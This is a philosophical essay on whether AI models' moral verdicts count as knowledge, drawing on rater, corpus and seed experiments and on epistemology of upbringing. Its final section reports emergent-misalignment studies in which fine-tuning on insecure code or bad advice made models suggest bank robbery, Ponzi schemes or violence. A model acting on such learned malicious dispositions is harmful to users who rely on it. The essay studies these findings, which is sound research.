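Raters are the model's counterpart to parents and peers, so we want to know what happens when a developer replaces one group of raters with another. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to testing this. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities of a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models separately on the ratings of liberals and conservatives, women and men, and white and Black participants.

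The differences between the resulting models were consistent but small. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was about as large. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. In each case, the model with the better score was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original replies more harshly. GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

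People within each group also often disagreed with one another, which limits how much a model can learn from the group as a whole. When several people rated the same reply, their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points when they used only the majority's view and 4 points when they kept only the replies on which all raters agreed. This may be partly because keeping every rating leaves more data to train on. Neither majority voting nor keeping only unanimous replies has an obvious counterpart in a child's upbringing, since parents who disagree don't usually hide their disagreement from the child in these ways.

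Toxicity and emotional awareness depend on how a reply is worded, not on its moral verdict, since a model can defend slavery tactfully. Nobody seems to have trained models on different groups of raters and then compared their moral verdicts. Ali and colleagues' results give some reason to expect small differences, while Liu and colleagues' results suggest large ones if the groups disagree about the specific questions in the training data.

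Almost all liberals and conservatives in Germany and the United States think slavery is wrong, so it would hardly matter which of these groups did the rating on slavery. To find a large group of raters who approve of it, a developer would need people from another century, and that change is more like a person being born in a different era than being born to different parents.

### Other languages, developers and centuries

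Nobody has pretrained two otherwise identical large models on the writings of different cultures and published a comparison of their moral verdicts. Three sources provide indirect evidence, but none separates the effect of the corpus from the effects of other factors.

A model's moral verdicts can depend on the language of the question. Text in Hindi and text in English come from different people, so a model trained on both may have learned different things from each. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on moral questions in six languages, and the models gave different verdicts on translations of the same question. For one set of dilemmas, the study also compared the models' answers with the majority answers of speakers of each language. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic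 and 0.32 in Hindi.

The reasons these models gave suggest that they apply much the same moral ideas in every language, but less skilfully in their weaker languages, rather than having a separate morality for each one. When Farid and colleagues looked more closely at one model, they found that it appealed mainly to consequences in five of the languages, and to duty only in Hindi. The values it emphasised in a language seldom matched those of its speakers. Only about 3% of the text in the models' responses matched their training data word for word, so they were not simply copying what Hindi or Russian writers had said.

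A mistake caused by a model's poor Hindi still counts against safety if the case is close and the method is the same. Asking a question in another language is a smaller change than retraining, since the weights don't change. But low scores don't always reflect mistakes, because they measure agreement with a majority of the people asked, and the majority may be wrong in any language.

Comparing models from different companies provides further evidence. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The descriptions included a teenager chuckling at an amputee on the subway and an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample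 of Americans.

Models from the same company tended to resemble one another. Most models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more severely than the American sample did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less severely. The difference was greatest for disloyalty. Larger and newer models were usually further from the human average than smaller and older ones.

These are mostly differences of degree. The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did, and one model can rate the employee's joke "not too wrong" and another "somewhat wrong" without either making a serious moral mistake. The companies also differ in their text, raters, written principles and algorithms. Kirgis thinks post-training may explain the clustering but acknowledges that the survey cannot show which stage was responsible.

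Models trained on old text provide the third kind of evidence. Luo and colleagues compare their own model with four others whose text ends in 1875, 1899, 1900 and 1930. It would be easy to ask all five about slavery, colonial rule or votes for women, and their answers would be the closest we have to those of a model trained a century ago. No one has yet published such a survey, and the results would be hard to interpret because the oldest of these models are small and might give poor answers on any subject.

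The *Wieszcz-XIX* developers decided not to suppress their models' antisemitic output, because that would make the models less useful to historians. A developer's tests may therefore not keep a model's verdicts safe. Companies that sell chatbots would discard a model that wrote such things, but developers with other aims may keep it on purpose.

Yakura and colleagues suggest an experiment that would isolate the effect of the corpus much better. Researchers would take a model trained on text from before 1931 and continue training two copies of it towards 1950, one with material about the Second World War and one without. Any difference between the copies would come from their later training text. Yakura and colleagues want to use the models to study how people think about history, but the design would also suit moral questions. Training two copies of a model on nineteenth-century text, with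 abolitionist writing removed for one of them, would come close to testing the slaveholders' library.

### The missing experiments

A model's moral verdict can change when the question changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling a personal conflict from another point of view reversed more than a fifth of four models' verdicts. Changing the wording to suggest more or less blame reversed about a tenth. Liu and colleagues tested three ordinary chatbots that they had not trained on opinions. When they reversed the options, the chatbots' choices differed about half the time from their choices under other versions of the prompt.

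These figures don't measure how often a different training run would have produced a different verdict. A model could give the same answer to every wording of a question but a different answer if trained from another seed, and a model whose answers vary with the wording could vary in the same way under every seed. Retraining gives us close cases only if we define the model's method to include its training, whereas rewording the question can give us close cases even if we define the method more narrowly.

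There is almost no public evidence about how retraining affects the most capable models. Leading laboratories don't publish repeated runs, and a full run is too expensive for most others to attempt. Van der Wal and colleagues note that another team trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from different seeds but never released them.

Even a complete set of ten would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose that a proportion e of all seeds would lead to a false verdict on slavery. The chance that n randomly seeded models would all get it right is (1 − e)ⁿ. If all n do get it right, we can be 95% confident only that e is below

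1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This limit is 63% for three seeds (the number in most of the post-training experiments), 26% for ten, and 3% for a hundred. Williamson allows no errors in close cases, so no number of successful runs could establish that a verdict was safe in his sense.

A laboratory could repeat only the post-training, which costs far less, and ask each version about slavery and similar practices. But all the versions would share a base model, and experiments by Itzhak et al. and Christian et al. suggest that the base model has a large and lasting influence.

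## Does the objection also rule out human moral knowledge?

A model's moral verdicts depend on its training, as a person's moral views depend on their upbringing. To compare the two more exactly, we can write the safety objection as numbered premises. Suppose a model correctly answers that slavery is wrong, and that this answer is a belief.

1. The model knows that slavery is wrong only if it could not easily have had a false belief on the matter by the same method.
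2. The same method, training, could easily have led it to believe that slavery is permissible.
3. Slavery would still have been wrong.
4. The model could therefore easily have had a false belief on the matter by the same method.
5. The model therefore does not know that slavery is wrong.

Now suppose that a woman believes slavery is wrong. The human version replaces training with upbringing.

1. She knows that slavery is wrong only if she could not easily have had a false belief on the matter by the same method.
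2. The same method, absorbing the views around her as she grew up, could easily have led her to believe that slavery is permissible.
3. Slavery would still have been wrong.
4. She could therefore easily have had a false belief on the matter by the same method.
5. She therefore does not know that slavery is wrong.

Both conclusions follow from their premises. The safety requirement applies to any believer, and the wrongness of slavery doesn't depend on who is thinking about it. So anyone who accepts the argument about the model but rejects the argument about the woman has to find a difference between training and upbringing. They could say that training could easily have instilled the opposite belief while upbringing could not, or that she formed her belief by a better method than absorbing the views around her.

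### From Mill's churchman to Sher

People noticed that beliefs depend on upbringing long before anyone had a theory of safety. In *The Epistemology of Enculturation*, Joshua White (2016) cites the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that the Ethiopians' gods were dark and flat-nosed while the Thracians' had blue eyes and red hair.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that the causes that made a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking, yet it never troubles the man that "mere accident" decided whose opinions he trusts. Mill was defending free discussion. He argued that whole ages are as fallible as individuals, so the churchman should not be so sure of himself merely because those around him agree, but he did not say that the churchman knows nothing.

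Philip Kitcher, whom Joshua White quotes, argues that if Christians had grown up among Aboriginal Australians, they would have believed in the Dreamtime with the same conviction and on the same sort of basis as they now believe in the Resurrection. He concludes that such doctrines are all on a par and that we should trust none of them.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen applied the question to his own beliefs in his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. He grew up among working-class Marxists in Montreal and thought that a childhood in a richer part of the city would have left him much less left-wing. In his best-known example, he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because Europe sounded more romantic. He came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which hold because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, such as "it is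 raining", which depend on how the world is. Most Oxford philosophers of his generation accepted this distinction and most who studied at Harvard rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he believed in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. He found this disturbing, but he didn't think that people with such beliefs were ordinarily irrational, and he suggested setting the puzzle aside.

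Sher (2001), in *But I Could Be Wrong*, applies this worry to morality. He says that with a sufficiently different upbringing, almost any of us would now have very different moral beliefs and habits of moral judgment. The difference in habits makes it harder to escape the problem by reflecting, because we would reflect differently too.

Sher argues that contingency and controversy together challenge the authority of our moral judgments. Contingency is less worrying when people with the same evidence don't disagree. Someone from a prescientific society might blame disease on spirits, and Sher would have done so too with that background. But he can see why his own background is better for learning about disease, because it gave him evidence that the other society lacks. Thoughtful people who have weighed the same evidence seldom dispute his factual beliefs. When they do, as over the causes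 of poverty that persists across generations, he thinks both sides should be less confident.

Mill, Cohen and Sher ask how we should react when we notice that our beliefs depend on our background. But a belief can be unsafe without anyone noticing, and a safe belief can still seem suspect. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) imagines that Cohen could not have gone to Harvard because the United States had blacklisted him for his communist sympathies. There would then have been no real risk of his adopting Harvard's view, but White thinks this does nothing to relieve Cohen's apparent problem. A model would be in a similar position if its developer could obtain only one training corpus. Answering Cohen's worry is therefore not quite the same as answering the safety objection, though both require us to decide which other backgrounds matter.

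### When should we expect to be mistaken?

A belief can be well supported even if something caused it, because the cause may also be evidence for it. White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory supports the belief. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a belief but doesn't bear on whether it is true. Cohen's choice of university is an irrelevant influence on his belief about analytic truths, but it is relevant to his belief about where he studied.

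White argues that someone could always disagree with us, so the mere possibility of disagreement is no evidence that we are wrong. Actual disagreement can be evidence, because it is more likely if we are wrong than if we are right. The same reasoning applies to random seeds. Suppose that a second model, trained from a new seed, would contradict the first on 5% of the questions that the first gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If the two models contradict each other, the odds that the first is wrong become eight times as high, which raises a 1% chance of error to about 7%. The mere possibility that another seed would have led to a different verdict leaves the chance at 1%.

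Vavova also distinguishes possible error from probable error. In one of her cases, you watch a short video as part of an experiment and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you that the therapy works, so you get your grandmother a puppy. An email then tells you that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data as strong support for their conclusion. You don't know which half you were in.

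You can't dismiss the email by saying that pet therapy works and that you were lucky to avoid the hidden cues, because you have good reason to think there was a 50% chance that you saw them. The experimenter might also have come across such cues, but she has no particular reason to think so, so she needn't worry.

Vavova concludes from such cases that we should revise our confidence in a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments and evidence for it. She rejects a stricter principle, on which we should also lose confidence if we merely lack an independent reason to think we are right. The stricter principle would require us to show that we are not brains in vats without using anything we learned from our senses. White worries that demands for independent support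 lead to general scepticism, and concludes that we must sometimes use our own reasoning to endorse that same reasoning. Vavova thinks her weaker principle makes this unnecessary.

Under her principle, how confident Cohen should be depends on what else he knows. If he thinks that Oxford and Harvard are equally good places to learn philosophy, and that there is a right answer about analytic truths, then something at one of them is leading students to the wrong answer. It could well be Oxford, so he should be less confident in the view he learned there. But suppose he learns that the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine was so charismatic that students adopted his views uncritically, while Oxford's A. J. Ayer was a bore. Cohen then has a reason to trust his Oxford training more that doesn't depend on whether the analytic-synthetic distinction is sound.

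Vavova's principle also gives different results for different changes to a model's training. If two runs differ only in their seeds and produce opposite verdicts on euthanasia, they are like Oxford and Harvard. Neither is better placed than the other, at least one is wrong, and we should be less confident in both. The slaveholders' library is more like Quine's Harvard. We have reason to distrust it even if we set aside our belief that slavery is wrong, because the people who picked the books had money at stake and left out the other side. (A developer who removed every defence of slavery from a modern corpus would be open to the charge of one-sidedness too, though not of greed.)

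The same two reasons count against a plantation upbringing. So on Vavova's principle, neither the woman nor the model has to lose confidence just because slaveholders would have taught them something else. It is unclear whether a model can revise its confidence in the way Vavova means, but someone deciding whether to rely on the model can ask whether there is independent reason to expect it to be wrong.

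The principle does treat people and models differently if we doubt all the moral beliefs of one or the other. Vavova imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets that belief aside, he has no way left to assess whether he is mistaken, so her principle doesn't require him to revise it. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we may likewise have too little left to judge how reliable we are about morality. But we can set aside all of a model's moral verdicts and still check them against our own. We can therefore find fault with a model more easily than with ourselves, but that doesn't show that its beliefs are less safe. The check also doesn't help anyone who doubts that people have moral knowledge.

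### Is disagreement the real problem?

Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, gives an example in which contingency is harmless. Albert believes that the corner shop closes at midnight. One night, unable to sleep after eating too much spaghetti, he goes for a walk and finds the shop open at one in the morning. If he had liked spaghetti less, he would still believe that the shop closes at midnight, but that is no reason to doubt what he has just seen. Similarly, a model may know a museum's opening hours only because one web page happened to be in its corpus. The safety condition can allow for Albert's case, because he formed his old belief by a different method from his new one.

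Mogensen's explanation is that if contingency ever undermines a belief, it does so through disagreement. He calls this the Disagreement Hypothesis and defended it again in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2016). An obvious difficulty is that sometimes nobody disagrees. Cohen said he would be less sure of his egalitarianism if he had an identical twin who had grown up in a more conventional home and was relaxed about limited inequality. He thought it made no difference that he had no such twin.

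Mogensen defends Cohen on this point with a story about a restaurant bill. You calculate that each of eighteen diners owes $43. The other seventeen, all experts at mental arithmetic, get $45, so you should doubt your answer. Now suppose you foresee their answer and use a mind-changing ray gun to make them all say $43. You should doubt your answer just as much, because your ray gun has nothing to do with the size of the bill. Mogensen concludes that disagreement that would have occurred but for some arbitrary condition matters as much as actual disagreement. He compares this to learning that Bob's fingerprints would be on a murder weapon if its handle could hold fingerprints, which is as incriminating as finding them there.

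Cohen could only imagine his twin, but a developer can train a model's twin by repeating the training with a new seed. If that second model would have approved of slavery, and the developer skipped the run to save money, the disagreement is missing for an arbitrary reason, and we should react as if the second model existed. We needn't react this way if the second model only could have approved of slavery. Like White, Mogensen thinks that merely possible disagreement adds nothing to what we already knew about our fallibility.

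A belief can also be unsafe even when few disagree with it. If only three seeds in a hundred would lead a model to approve of slavery, so small a minority would presumably give us little reason to doubt the other ninety-seven. But three errors in close cases are enough to rule out knowledge on Williamson's version of safety.

Mogensen thinks it matters why people disagree. If we disagree about immigration and wages only because you haven't seen a new paper, I don't need to change my mind. I have more reason to if you would read the paper and find it full of mistakes. The slaveholders' model seems like someone who hasn't seen the paper, because its library leaves out the abolitionists. We could find out by showing it their arguments and asking again. Some educated slaveholders did know those arguments and rejected them, so missing evidence doesn't explain their disagreement. Bias might explain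 it, since they profited from slavery, just as bias explains why a father overrates his daughter's violin playing. A model doesn't profit from slavery, but it could copy the bias of writers who did.

If Mogensen is right, the objection is hard to limit to AI. Someone who defends slavery disagrees with every person or model that condemns it. The treatises of nineteenth-century slaveholders challenge a user's belief as much as a model's. And if a carefully trained model approved of slavery for no reason that anyone could find, its users might have reason to reconsider their views, as might other models.

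Vavova doubts that disagreement is the whole explanation. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would still be suspect. Mogensen could answer that people would have disagreed if the dictator had left them alone. But Vavova worries that their actual beliefs may not come from a reliable source, and she thinks disagreement is only one way to find this out. AI models could also agree because they share a mistake, since developers sometimes train them on one another's answers.

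### Slavery and the flat earth

Williamson rejects the premise that we could easily have approved of slavery. The objector imagines a society where approval of slavery is deeply rooted and people think anyone who questions it is crazy, and argues that you would have approved too if you had grown up there. Williamson imagines a society where belief in a flat earth is just as deeply rooted and doubters seem just as crazy. In both cases, upbringing produces the belief and the fact stays the same. Everyone in the debate agrees that we know the earth is round, so the flat-earth society must be too remote a possibility to affect our knowledge. Williamson asks why the slavery-tolerant society should be any different.

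The objector might answer that we rely on scientific experts for the shape of the earth. Williamson points out that the flat-earth society could have supposed experts too, who might know far more than their neighbours and give complicated explanations of why the earth cannot be round. The objector will say that only our experts are genuine. Williamson accepts that we may argue this way, but doing so uses what we know about the earth to dismiss the flat-earth society. A moral realist can then use our knowledge that slavery is wrong to dismiss the slavery-tolerant society as less morally advanced.

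This reply relies on the knowledge in dispute. Someone who doubts that we know slavery is wrong won't accept that knowledge as grounds for treating the slavery-tolerant society as distant. But Williamson suspects that the objector makes the opposite assumption, treating the society as close because they already think we lack the knowledge. This stand-off is enough for Williamson's main aim, which is to show that the objection hasn't refuted moral knowledge, but the reply won't convince anyone who already doubted that we have it.

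A stalemate over the objection does less to defend moral knowledge in models than in people. Williamson asks us to judge moral knowledge by normal standards, and we normally credit one another with knowing that slavery is wrong. We have no settled habit of crediting models with such knowledge, so their defenders can't appeal to one.

Williamson also gives an account of moral judgment on which we do more than absorb the views around us. When we hear that someone poisoned Alex, we can judge that the poisoning was wrong in much the same way as we judge that it was premeditated. We usually make both judgments by using a capacity to recognise cases, like the one we use to recognise types of plants or clothing, rather than by deducing them from a general principle. If a model has learned to recognise wrongs in this way, its method may also be better than repeating the views in its corpus. But slaveholders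 could recognise cruelty in other settings and still failed to see what was wrong with slavery, so having the capacity doesn't guarantee that it will work on a given question.

It is harder to say whether a model trained on pro-slavery text is as remote a possibility as Williamson's society. A developer would need only a collection of files and enough computing time to create the model, whereas the last two centuries would have had to go very differently for a society like ours to have kept slavery.

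But having the means to do something doesn't make it likely. A pharmacist has the means to poison her customers, but they are not in danger if she has no wish to. The developers of an ordinary chatbot had no wish to train it on a slaveholders' library. Even if they had, Williamson would probably count learning from such a library as a different method. So a pro-slavery model seems closer than his society when judged by how much would have to change, but not clearly closer when judged by how similar the believers and their methods are.

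### Would a model know that the earth is round?

The same argument applies to a model's belief that the earth is round. A developer could train a model on a library that flat-earthers had picked, and the earth would still be round. If the pro-slavery model is a close case because files are easy to swap, the flat-earth model should be a close case too. The actual model would then not know that the earth is round or that Augusta is the capital of Maine.

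An objector could accept this result and say that models know nothing they have learned from text. But then the objection is not specific to morality, and it is hard to keep it from applying to people too. Most of us learned the shape of the earth from teachers and books, and someone could have given us different books.

The objector might instead argue that the flat-earth model is more remote than the pro-slavery one. This is plausible, because a broad corpus discusses time zones, long-distance flights, satellites and lunar eclipses, all of which fit a round earth. If a developer added some flat-earth tracts, the model would probably still answer that the earth is round. To make it a consistent flat-earther, the developer would have to remove or rewrite much of the corpus's geography and astronomy. Making a model approve of slavery would not require those changes. We could test this by training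 small models on altered corpora and measuring how much text has to change before each verdict reverses.

A similar difference may exist for people. A navigator who acted on a flat-earth theory would have trouble with long voyages, while slave societies lasted for thousands of years without a comparable practical failure. Sher also thinks our background threatens our moral judgments more than our factual beliefs. Moral naturalists could reply that the suffering of enslaved people was plainly visible evidence that slaveholders ignored. But if the difference is real, it weakens Williamson's comparison for people as well as for models. Moral beliefs would be less safe than beliefs about the earth, whoever holds them, so the difference wouldn't make a model's moral beliefs less safe than its user's.

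### Three ways to respond

Someone who accepts both versions of the objection has to say that nobody knows slavery is wrong. They can still believe slavery is wrong and campaign against it, because the objection doesn't deny that it is wrong. But they have to say "slavery is wrong, but I don't know that it is", which sounds close to a contradiction. They must also admit that developers who test models for moral mistakes don't know the right answers. And they have to either explain why moral beliefs could go wrong more easily than beliefs about the earth's shape, or accept that nobody knows the earth's shape either.

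Someone who rejects both versions has to say that being raised as a slaveholder and being trained on a slaveholders' library are distant cases or involve different methods. They must then credit a model with moral knowledge if it has beliefs and meets the other requirements for knowledge, though they can do this for some questions and not others. If a different random seed could easily have reversed a model's verdict on euthanasia, the model doesn't know whether euthanasia is wrong, however secure its belief about slavery. The same is true of a person who could easily have held the opposite view of euthanasia. Crediting a model with some moral knowledge also doesn't mean relying on all its moral advice, since a user may be unable to tell which verdicts are safe.

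Someone could also accept one version of the objection and reject the other, usually by denying moral knowledge to models and granting it to people. This requires a difference between models and people that affects how easily each could have been wrong. One candidate is that developers can reverse a model's moral views with far less effort than it takes to reverse a person's. If that is true even when we describe the two methods of forming beliefs equally broadly, models' moral beliefs may be less safe from error than people's. Running on chips isn't enough of a difference. Developers' choice of training text isn't enough either, because parents and governments choose what children learn. A fault in models' moral beliefs that is unrelated to safety would be a separate objection.

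## Are a model's moral beliefs easier to redirect than a person's?

Someone who credits people, but not models, with moral knowledge could argue that a company's staff decide which values a model should have and could have decided differently, and that a little further training can change many of a model's answers at once. Both claims are largely true. But they bear on safety from error only if the changes could easily have happened by the same method, and they distinguish models from people only if nothing similar is true of people.

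### A few people choose a model's values

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published and revised the principles they train their models on. Anthropic released its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude*, 2026) and replaced it in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the new text to produce training examples and rank answers, so changing the wording can change the model. OpenAI announced its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants from its models, in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*). It explained later changes in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, *Model Release Notes* and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

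| Date | Document | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Constitution | Instructions against harmful or unhelpful answers |
| May 2024 | Model Spec | Rules such as obeying the law and protecting privacy, and defaults such as encouraging fairness |
| February 2025 | Model Spec | More emphasis on intellectual freedom |
| September 2025 | Model Spec | Limits on what a model may do on a user's behalf without agreement |
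| October 2025 | Model Spec | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on a chatbot |
| December 2025 | Model Spec | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| January 2026 | Constitution | A shift from fixed rules to general principles, with some absolute bans, such as on helping to make bioweapons |
| August 2026 | Model Spec | Guidance on false premises and on relationships with teenagers |
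| October 2026 | Model Spec | Reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care |

None of these changes reversed a basic moral judgment. In its 2023 text, Anthropic told the model to prefer whichever answer most opposed torture and slavery. It moved away from such instructions because Claude had trouble applying them to new situations, not because anyone there had come to doubt that slavery is wrong. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and judged them similar philosophically and in practice.

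The staff could have chosen different values at each revision, but they kept the basic ones. This is some evidence that they could not easily have chosen very bad values. The evidence is weak, though, because people who revise a document usually start from the old version, so a serious moral mistake in the first version might also have been kept.

The revisions did change the companies' answers to harder questions, such as when a chatbot should discourage a lonely person from relying on it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that models often face questions with no generally accepted moral answer. One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan without insisting that the user first justify the business ethically. The same staff could easily have decided the opposite. A model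 that learned from the example that there is nothing wrong with helping to start a tobacco company could then easily have learned that it is wrong. But the example is mainly about what the model should say. A doctor who treats smokers without lecturing them may still think that tobacco companies act wrongly.

It is also hard to argue that too few people make these choices. OpenAI reports that dozens of its employees have written parts of the Spec and that anyone in the company can propose changes. A child's values may depend mostly on two parents, who seldom write their principles down or ask anyone else to check them. A church council or an education ministry can choose what millions of children learn, as the Nazi government did. A company may train a model on values that its own staff reject, but ministries have also made teachers teach values they reject.

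Developers also have less control than their documents suggest. Millions of other people wrote the training text, and a base model's leanings can survive a great deal of post-training. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully match its Model Spec, partly because training sometimes teaches them things nobody intended.

One company's moral mistake can reach hundreds of millions of users, while most parents can mislead only their own children. This is a good reason to care who writes a model's principles, but it doesn't make the model's beliefs less safe. Whether a pupil could easily have been wrong about slavery depends on what her teacher could easily have taught her, not on how many other pupils the teacher has.

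### Is post-training a kind of indoctrination?

Perhaps the trouble with a model's values is how developers instil them, and not that developers might have chosen others. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, make this kind of argument about people, using the example of Ernest, a minister in 1880s New York who preaches against votes for women. A radical aunt once interested him in feminist writing, but his seminary teachers reprimanded him for it, and his community approved when he returned to the usual view. When the aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because of his upbringing, she suspects that his teachers trained him to hold the view whatever the arguments were, and isn't just pointing out that he might have grown up elsewhere.

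Mogensen thinks that such challenges work by reminding us of disagreement. DiPaolo and Simpson reply that they can also reveal indoctrination, which is education that produces something like absolute and inflexible acceptance by needlessly bypassing or stunting a person's ability to reason. They list five typical practices: discouraging critical questions, treating belief as a matter of loyalty, teaching pupils to distrust anyone who disagrees, attaching pride to accepting a belief and shame to rejecting it, and repeating the belief far more often than ordinary teaching requires. Indoctrination comes in degrees, and it need not be intentional or involve all five practices.

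Post-training resembles some of these practices more than others. It is repetitive, but networks need many examples to learn almost anything, so the repetition may not be excessive. Rewards are a little like praise and shame because they strengthen an answer without giving a reason for it, though nobody knows whether a model feels anything when it gets one. The resemblance to loyalty is weaker, since the Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority but doesn't require models to believe OpenAI's moral opinions out of allegiance. Models have also usually read opposing moral views, which a child in a closed sect may never hear.

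It is harder to say whether post-training bypasses a model's ability to reason. DiPaolo and Simpson consider a father who sternly tells his toddler not to touch the stove. He gives no argument and may frighten her, but this does no harm because she can't yet follow an argument and the order won't stop her from learning to. Early post-training may be similar, if a base model has no settled ability to weigh reasons. A model that can already work through a moral argument is more like an older child, and we might expect its developers to persuade it.

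Anthropic's shift from rules to principles looks like a step towards persuasion, but adding reasons to the training text doesn't ensure that the model accepts a principle because the reasons are good. If the text gave bad reasons for a false principle, training would still push the model towards answers that fit the principle. Developers could test whether a capable model would resist by training copies of it on good and bad arguments for the same conclusions. Children sometimes do resist what they are taught, as when more educated children reject their parents' politics.

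DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination, in the settings where people actually use it, produces more false beliefs than true ones. Even a Christian who approves of how her own church teaches should accept this, because she thinks most other groups that indoctrinate their children teach them falsehoods. Someone who learns that a belief of theirs came from indoctrination should therefore become less confident in it, much as they would if they learned that a news story came from a satirical website. In a footnote, DiPaolo and Simpson add that indoctrinated beliefs probably aren't knowledge, because indoctrination is an unsafe way to form beliefs.

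This argument doesn't carry over easily to models. It relies on indoctrinating groups contradicting one another, but the leading developers' models give similar answers to most basic moral questions and rank kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people do. Few users could say that, by their own standards, most of what post-training teaches about right and wrong is false. That could change if every sect and government trained its own model. Post-training's record would then be more like indoctrination's, even though the technique would be the same.

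Many people also learned through repetition and shame that slavery and racism are wrong, long before they could have argued why. If that counts as indoctrination, much human moral knowledge was acquired through indoctrination. If it is as harmless as the order about the stove, much of post-training may be harmless too.

Models also differ from Ernest in how easily they can be redirected. Indoctrination is supposed to make beliefs rigid, but developers can often change a model's answers with surprisingly little training.

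### How a little training can change many answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply whose code had a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

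In Betley and colleagues' original study, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but only about 6% of the time to 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). A version trained on secure code did not become misaligned. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests asked for the same insecure code for a course on computer security, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

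In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice. Rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it any, also made it misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

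Other models are much less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each, and asked them to complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would go after the person with a gun. Only this model and one other, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with only one seed, so chance partly determined whether the effects of training spread to other subjects.

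Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early did not work for reckless medical advice, because all 12 models became misaligned while they were still learning to give it.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in open models and found recurring stories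 about villains and domination. On this account, a model has already learned how villains talk from its original training data, and the fine-tuning makes it talk like one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning examples. The less similar a question was, the less evil the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its answers showed no such pattern. Rewriting the examples from advice into code, or the reverse, roughly halved the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the misalignment was broad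 but uneven, and partly predictable before training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

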